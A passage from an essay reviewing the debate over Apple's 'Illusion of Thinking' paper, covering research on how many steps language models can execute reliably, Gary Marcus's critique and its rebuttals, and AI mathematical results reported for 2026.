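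Khan and colleagues infer two levels of ability, with GPT-4o able to carry out a plan and o4-mini able to revise one. Three conversations without success rates are weak evidence for this. The 20-pair puzzle is also easier than it looks, since Gemini 2.5 Pro solved even the 100-pair version without tools.

### How long a procedure a model can carry out

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that Apple mistook failures of execution for failures of reasoning. They designed a task that needs no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns common five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. The model then receives a list of words, looks up their numbers and keeps a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "grape" is −30, the total goes from 0 to 12 to −18.

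Even this proved difficult over many steps. In one experiment, models received one new word per turn and had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time, but even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

The models also became less accurate as a conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the earlier answers with a chosen mixture of right and wrong ones. The more wrong answers the conversation contained, the more often the model was wrong at turn 100. They call this self-conditioning, and suggest that a model trained to continue text plausibly follows mistakes with more mistakes. Larger models did better in long conversations but were still susceptible to self-conditioning.

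Reasoning versions of the Qwen3 models did not have this problem, perhaps because their reasoning traces didn't refer back to earlier answers. It could still affect a reasoning model partway through a long Hanoi solution, because the model's own earlier moves are part of the text it is continuing. If so, the error rate would rise as the list of moves grew, and accuracy would fall more steeply than it would with a constant error rate, as Claude's did between seven and eight disks.

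Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps a model can complete in a single reply with at least 80% accuracy. DeepSeek-R1, one of the models Apple had tested, completed just over 100.

| Model | Steps in one reply at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

If errors are independent and equally likely at every step, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 steps and Claude 4 Sonnet about one in 1,900. Small gains in accuracy therefore let a model complete many more steps. A model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, that rises to 693 steps.

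These results show that the length of procedure a model can carry out varied enormously between models released only months apart, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed barrier. They don't show that GPT-5 could write out the 2,047 moves for 11 disks. Numbers can be added in any order, as Sinha and colleagues acknowledge, while each Hanoi move depends on the position before it.

### A million moves without an error

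In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used gpt-4.1-mini, a small standard model from OpenAI, and made a separate request for every move. Each prompt contained the rules, the current position, the previous move and the simple alternating method for an even number of disks. The model returned the next move and the new position, and a program put both into the next prompt.

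The system asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. Suppose each answer is correct with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with one another, which is the worst case. With a required lead of k votes, the correct answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

Most answers in the experiment had an error rate of around one in a thousand. At that rate, a lead of one vote gives practically no chance of finishing all 20 disks without an error. A lead of two raises the chance to about 35%, and a lead of three to about 99.9%. The system also threw away badly formatted answers and those longer than 750 tokens, because about 10% of answers longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong.

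Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. The position listed each peg's disks from the bottom up. But in the wrong answers that Meyerson and colleagues print, the model treated the first disk listed as the top one and moved disk 13 onto a peg where disk 2 was on top.

The model didn't have to find a method, divide up the task or remember the position over a long reply, and the voting corrected its mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues say that they tested execution, not insight, and they take no position on whether the models reason.

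However, one of their measurements bears on Apple's claim, because the error rate per move hardly changed as they added disks. When the model is given the method and the current position, a move on a large tower is no harder than one on a small tower. At one error per thousand moves, even a system without voting would solve eight disks about 77% of the time, compared with 18.2% for DeepSeek-R1 in a single reply. The current position alone is probably not enough, since Gemini 2.5 Pro also had it when working through the tower in instalments and still failed at about eight disks and above.

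### Results from 2026

In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue that the models' architecture limits how long a procedure the models can follow. They gave twelve models puzzles that require a sequence of operations to turn one arrangement of items into another. Accuracy was 17–42% without tools and 76–94% with them. Without tools, it fell below 50% once a puzzle needed somewhere between 19 and 31 operations. GPT-4o, for example, solved 78% of puzzles that needed ten operations and 34% of those that needed 30.

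Guo and colleagues argue that as the reasoning gets longer, attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, spreads over more text. The model then loses track of the current state, so each step is more error-prone than the last. Training a model on the shortest solutions raised accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and prompts that encouraged longer reasoning raised it by only 0.8. Both results are consistent with an architectural limit, but the direct evidence for the mechanism is weak, because they estimate that the spreading they measured accounts for only about 11% of the increase in errors.

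A general limit of 19 to 31 steps cannot be right, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the seven-disk tower, which takes 127 moves, almost 80% of the time. The permutation puzzles are harder in that the model has to find the sequence of operations as well as keep track of the state.

*Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends Apple's approach to nine puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, and to newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 Pro. It still finds limits that depend on complexity. On the Tower of Hanoi, it points to local errors that compound quickly as the solution gets longer. Stronger models have since overtaken these two models.

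## What the paper was taken to show about AI progress

In June 2025 Ruben Hassid, the creator of an AI tool for writing LinkedIn posts, wrote on X that Apple had proved that reasoning models "don't actually reason at all". The post drew 12 million views, and VentureBeat quoted it in the article *Do reasoning models really think or not*. Apple's researchers had claimed less, but the debate had already moved from puzzles to the future of the technology. Gary Marcus made the fullest case that language models would not lead to human-level AI, in an essay that more than 150,000 people read.

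### Marcus's case against language models

In the essay, which Communications of the ACM republished, Marcus argues that neural networks generalise within the range of data they were trained on (their training distribution) but tend to fail outside it. He has made this argument since 1998, when he showed that early networks failed in this way on simple mathematics and sentence prediction. A year later he reported that seven-month-old infants could extrapolate in ways the standard networks of the time could not. Marcus sees Apple's results as the same weakness in newer models. He concludes that language models are not a direct route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.

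Marcus's argument is hard to test because outsiders don't know what the training data contain. The data surely include the method for the Tower of Hanoi, which is the same for eight disks as for seven, but they may well not include a written list of the 255 moves that eight disks require. If a longer list counts as outside the training distribution, the argument covers the result, but then it predicts little beyond what a small chance of error at each move would predict.

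Marcus had drawn the same lesson from *GSM-Symbolic*, the 2024 paper in which Apple researchers varied the wording of school mathematics problems. In *LLMs don’t do formal reasoning*, he quotes a summary by Mehrdad Farajtabar, the senior author, who wrote that the team had found no evidence of formal reasoning and that changing the names in a problem could alter results by about 10%. Another test, GSM-NoOp, added irrelevant details. A problem about counting fruit might mention that five were small, and a model might then subtract five.

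The name changes are better evidence than the added details, because a name can't affect the arithmetic, while a person may reasonably assume that an odd detail in an exam question is there for a purpose. But even the name changes only show that the models were partly relying on surface features, since a model that loses ten points when the names change is still solving many of the altered problems.

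Marcus concedes that his argument from Apple's puzzles has a weakness, since many people also make mistakes with eight disks. He replies that we invented computers to do long, tedious calculations reliably, and that AGI should combine human adaptiveness with that reliability. In his replies to critics, he adds that cars have more stamina than people and calculators don't make arithmetical errors. He also thinks that people fail at such puzzles mostly for lack of memory, and that this doesn't excuse the failures of a model with gigabytes of it.

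This is a good argument for demanding reliable machines, but it no longer concerns whether the models reason. If mistakes with eight disks don't show that people can't reason, they don't show that models can't either. The remark about memory is also misleading, because those gigabytes mostly hold what a model learned in training. The model has to work out the current position of the disks from the text in front of it.

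Iman Mirzadeh, one of the Apple paper's two lead authors, told Marcus that the team's argument didn't depend on comparing the models with people. He pointed to the test in which the models were given the algorithm, and to what the researchers had seen in the reasoning traces, and concluded that the models' "process is not logical and intelligent".

Although Marcus counts Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, as an ally, Kambhampati's work makes the second part of this harder to defend. His papers show that a chain of thought doesn't always correspond to what the model does, and that a trace can look correct and still end in a wrong answer. He warns against treating traces as thoughts. If a trace is an unreliable record of the process behind an answer, an illogical trace is weak evidence that the process was illogical. Apple's counts of correct and incorrect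 move lists in the traces are still valid as descriptions of the text.

Kambhampati was also perhaps the first to show that a reasoning model, OpenAI's o1, did acceptably on small planning problems and much worse on larger ones. His conclusion is milder than Marcus's. He told Marcus that the models' failure to learn any single algorithm reliably is "not a complete deal killer" for using them. He thinks they learn to approximate the steps of an algorithm over longer and longer outputs.

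Marcus accepts that bigger models often do better, but says nobody can know in advance whether a model is big enough for a given problem. He argues that models that solve the Tower of Hanoi with six disks and fail with eight give an illusion of mastery, so users have to test everything. DeepSeek-R1's failure at nine disks was predictable from its score at eight, but Claude's sharp drop was not, so his warning is sensible for anyone who has to rely on a model.

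Critics also complained that Apple had tested only four puzzles. Marcus agreed that the Tower of Hanoi, at least, is an imperfect test, but saw the results on all four as part of a pattern. He pointed to a Salesforce study in which models scored 35% on tasks that took several turns of conversation, and to work by Tal Linzen of New York University, in which models handled small artificial grammars and short strings but quickly lost accuracy on larger grammars and longer strings. Marcus later added that models scored zero on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. He predicted that "scores of papers" would reinforce Apple's results.

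He was right that more such papers would follow, and in 2026 researchers were still finding that accuracy fell as puzzles got larger. But a score of zero in mid-2025 shows only how the models performed then, and we need later results to judge whether they were near a ceiling.

### The case against a fundamental limit

METR researcher Lawrence Chan sees Apple's paper as part of a roughly sixty-year history of claims that neural networks have fundamental limits. Typically, someone picks a toy problem, shows that current networks fail once it is large enough, and concludes that such networks lack some general ability. Chan points out that many earlier failings went away as models grew and researchers worked on the problems. In 2019, for example, OpenAI's GPT-2 could barely put sentences together.

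A poor track record raises the standard of evidence for the latest claim, but doesn't prove it wrong. Chan wants people who make such claims to support them with a mathematical proof or a strong empirical trend, and to explain why further research wouldn't overcome the limit. Apple's experiments tested a few models at one point in time. Guo and colleagues' 2026 architectural argument comes closer to meeting Chan's standard, though their direct evidence for the mechanism is weak.

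Chan also rejects the idea that a system either reasons or merely memorises. People catch balls without solving equations, and much of their thinking relies on habits that worked before. Chan writes that he almost certainly couldn't list 1,023 Hanoi moves without a mistake and would write a program instead. When he repeated Apple's test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did something similar with nine or more disks. It wrote that the full list would be too long, provided the correct algorithm, and then gave a wrong list without working through it.

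Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "generalizable reasoning". It can mean the ability to apply a rule correctly to a problem of any size, as a computer program does, or the ability to find a good approach to an unfamiliar problem. Chan accepts that models may be unable to carry out thousands of steps by hand, which is a limit on the first ability. Apple's long Hanoi puzzles provide little evidence about the second, but the models' failures on short River Crossing puzzles are evidence of weakness in it.

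Others objected mainly to how Apple had presented its work. In *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that the experiments seem fine within their limits. Some commentators blamed the media for exaggerating the results, but Mowshowitz blames the abstract, which he considers misleading in the same way.

Mowshowitz also responds to Colin Fraser, who argues that anyone who can reliably carry out a sequence of logical steps can solve the Tower of Hanoi, so a model that can't solve it can't reliably carry out such steps. Mowshowitz replies that failing to do something in a particular test doesn't show an inability to do it. The distinction makes little difference to a user who needs the right answer, but it matters much more for forecasts. Developers may soon find ways to make a model use an ability it already has, whereas adding a missing ability could require a new kind of system.

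The programmer Simon Willison told Marcus that he had little interest in whether language models lead to AGI. He cared whether they have useful applications once people understand their limits, and he already found reasoning models useful, whether or not they could solve Apple's puzzles. Marcus answered that "some utility" didn't stop him from criticising claims that AGI is imminent. Both positions can be true, and Apple's experiments don't measure usefulness.

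### Apple's motives

Some readers suspected Apple of belittling a technology in which it had fallen behind. A commenter on Marcus's replies called this "almost in the realm of conspiracy theory", while a commenter on Mowshowitz's post imagined Apple executives commissioning the paper to distract from their lack of progress with Siri.

Apple did lag in AI, but suspicion about its motives doesn't help anyone decide whether the results are right. The researchers published their prompts, and Chan and others who reran the Hanoi test also saw the models fail. The flaws critics found, such as the impossible River Crossing puzzles, would be flaws in anyone's paper. The paper also continued a line of research from *GSM-Symbolic*, which several of the same researchers worked on. Anthropic and OpenAI have their own commercial reasons to publicise what their models can do.

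### Progress since June 2025

Soon after Apple's paper appeared, reasoning models earned gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In May 2026, according to Quanta Magazine, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved a famous open research problem in a single attempt. That September, OpenAI put thousands of AI agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The question is whether the equations break down, according to Conover (2026) in *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*.

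On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. Its models spent an average of three hours on each result, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, highlights a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, it is NP-hard to find even slightly better approximations than a standard method provides, so almost certainly no efficient algorithm can find them. Another proof shows that randomness adds no power to computers with very little memory.

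In November, Anthropic released a proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis and then one of VP≠VNP, an algebraic analogue of P≠NP. OpenAI released its own proof of VP≠VNP later the same day (Aaronson 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

These proofs refute the idea that reasoning models were close to a ceiling on hard problems. In June 2025 Marcus had approvingly quoted a software engineer who called language models "decent solvers of already solved problems". The 2026 models solved problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades, sometimes by unfamiliar methods. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had spent years on the Unique Games Conjecture, told Aaronson that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code".

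The successful systems are later models, and OpenAI hasn't disclosed how it produced the October results, so they are arguably no longer the "current approaches" that Apple had in mind. But they are still built around language models that reason at length, so anyone who considered such models a dead end in 2025 would have to explain which addition made the later systems succeed.

The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton (2026) raise a different objection in *The Industrialization of Noise*. They argue that a proof becomes mathematical knowledge only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that hundreds of unreadable manuscripts overwhelm the limited attention available for this. Aaronson, who welcomed the results, also noted that hardly anyone had yet understood any of the proofs. This is a serious problem for mathematicians, but it has little bearing on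 whether the models can solve hard problems, because a proof can be correct before anyone understands it.

In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) complains about sceptics who respond to each success by naming another feat that would change their minds. That is a fair criticism of anyone who took Apple's paper to show that the models couldn't reason, but it is less fair to those who doubted that a model could carry out a long procedure accurately on its own, because the proofs don't test that.

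### Long projects with a proof checker

Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem is the 2026 work that comes closest to a scaled-up version of Apple's test. Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the agents mainly had to work through a known argument in full detail. They wrote it in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer verify each line. Martin and colleagues (2026) compare the original project with a repeat in November in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*.

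| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Text the agents produced | about 6 billion tokens | about 2 billion tokens |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | one-seventh as long |
| Direction | a researcher | a lead agent |
| Shared record of the work | Prove2Me, a platform for formalising mathematics | a database and a code repository |

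The November agents had considerable help: a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the classical route, and 47 lemmas from the September proof. Still, they divided up the work and finished it without a person directing them, which is far beyond anything the models in "The Illusion of Thinking" attempted.

It doesn't follow that these models could write out a long Hanoi solution without an error. A model would need an error rate of no more than about one in 19 million lines to have an even chance of getting 13 million lines right on the first attempt. The agents didn't need anywhere near that accuracy, because Lean rejected faulty steps and they could try again. The agents also had help keeping track of their work. Claude's early attempts at the September project failed because the agents lost track of the project's state, and they succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, which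 recorded what they had proved and what was left to do.

The agents could be so accurate over millions of lines because Lean can reject bad steps. This doesn't explain where the ideas in the new proofs came from, since someone still has to come up with the steps that Lean checks.

### The latest statements from Apple's researchers and Marcus

Shojaee and colleagues last revised their abstract in November 2025, before any of the 2026 proofs. It still reports a "complete accuracy collapse" and "limitations in exact computation", and states that the models fail to use explicit algorithms. But it no longer calls the models "frontier", and it now describes the token budget they have when they cut their reasoning short as "remaining" rather than "adequate". The new wording of the budget is a small but sensible change, since a model can have tokens left without having enough to finish.

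Marcus responded to the proofs the day after OpenAI's October release. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the new system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or just a clever use of Lean and synthetic data with no generality at all. He complained that OpenAI had revealed neither its method nor its failure rate. Without the failure rate, readers can't tell from the 372 successes how often the system succeeds on a problem of a given difficulty.

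Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing". He stresses that Alpöge, a mathematician with expertise in AI, guided Claude for months, and that the 250,000-page solution relied on Lean and mathlib, a library of more than two million lines of formalised mathematics. Marcus compares it to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, a feat of brute force that led to little outside chess.

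His point about human guidance fits the Riemann proof better than the October results, since three hours of work per problem leaves a mathematician little time to give guidance. The comparison with Deep Blue also seems strained, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Anthropic sells Claude as a general-purpose model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes, designed three working electronic devices and helped engineers complete software migrations that would otherwise have been infeasible.

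Marcus is more convincing when he says that results are much easier to check in mathematics than in most other fields. Engineers can run a program or switch on a device to see whether it works, but a company that asks a model to negotiate a contract may not discover a mistake for years. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) still regards unreliability as a central weakness of language models. He accepts that the models may be getting better but doubts that they will improve fast enough to justify the trillions of dollars going into them.
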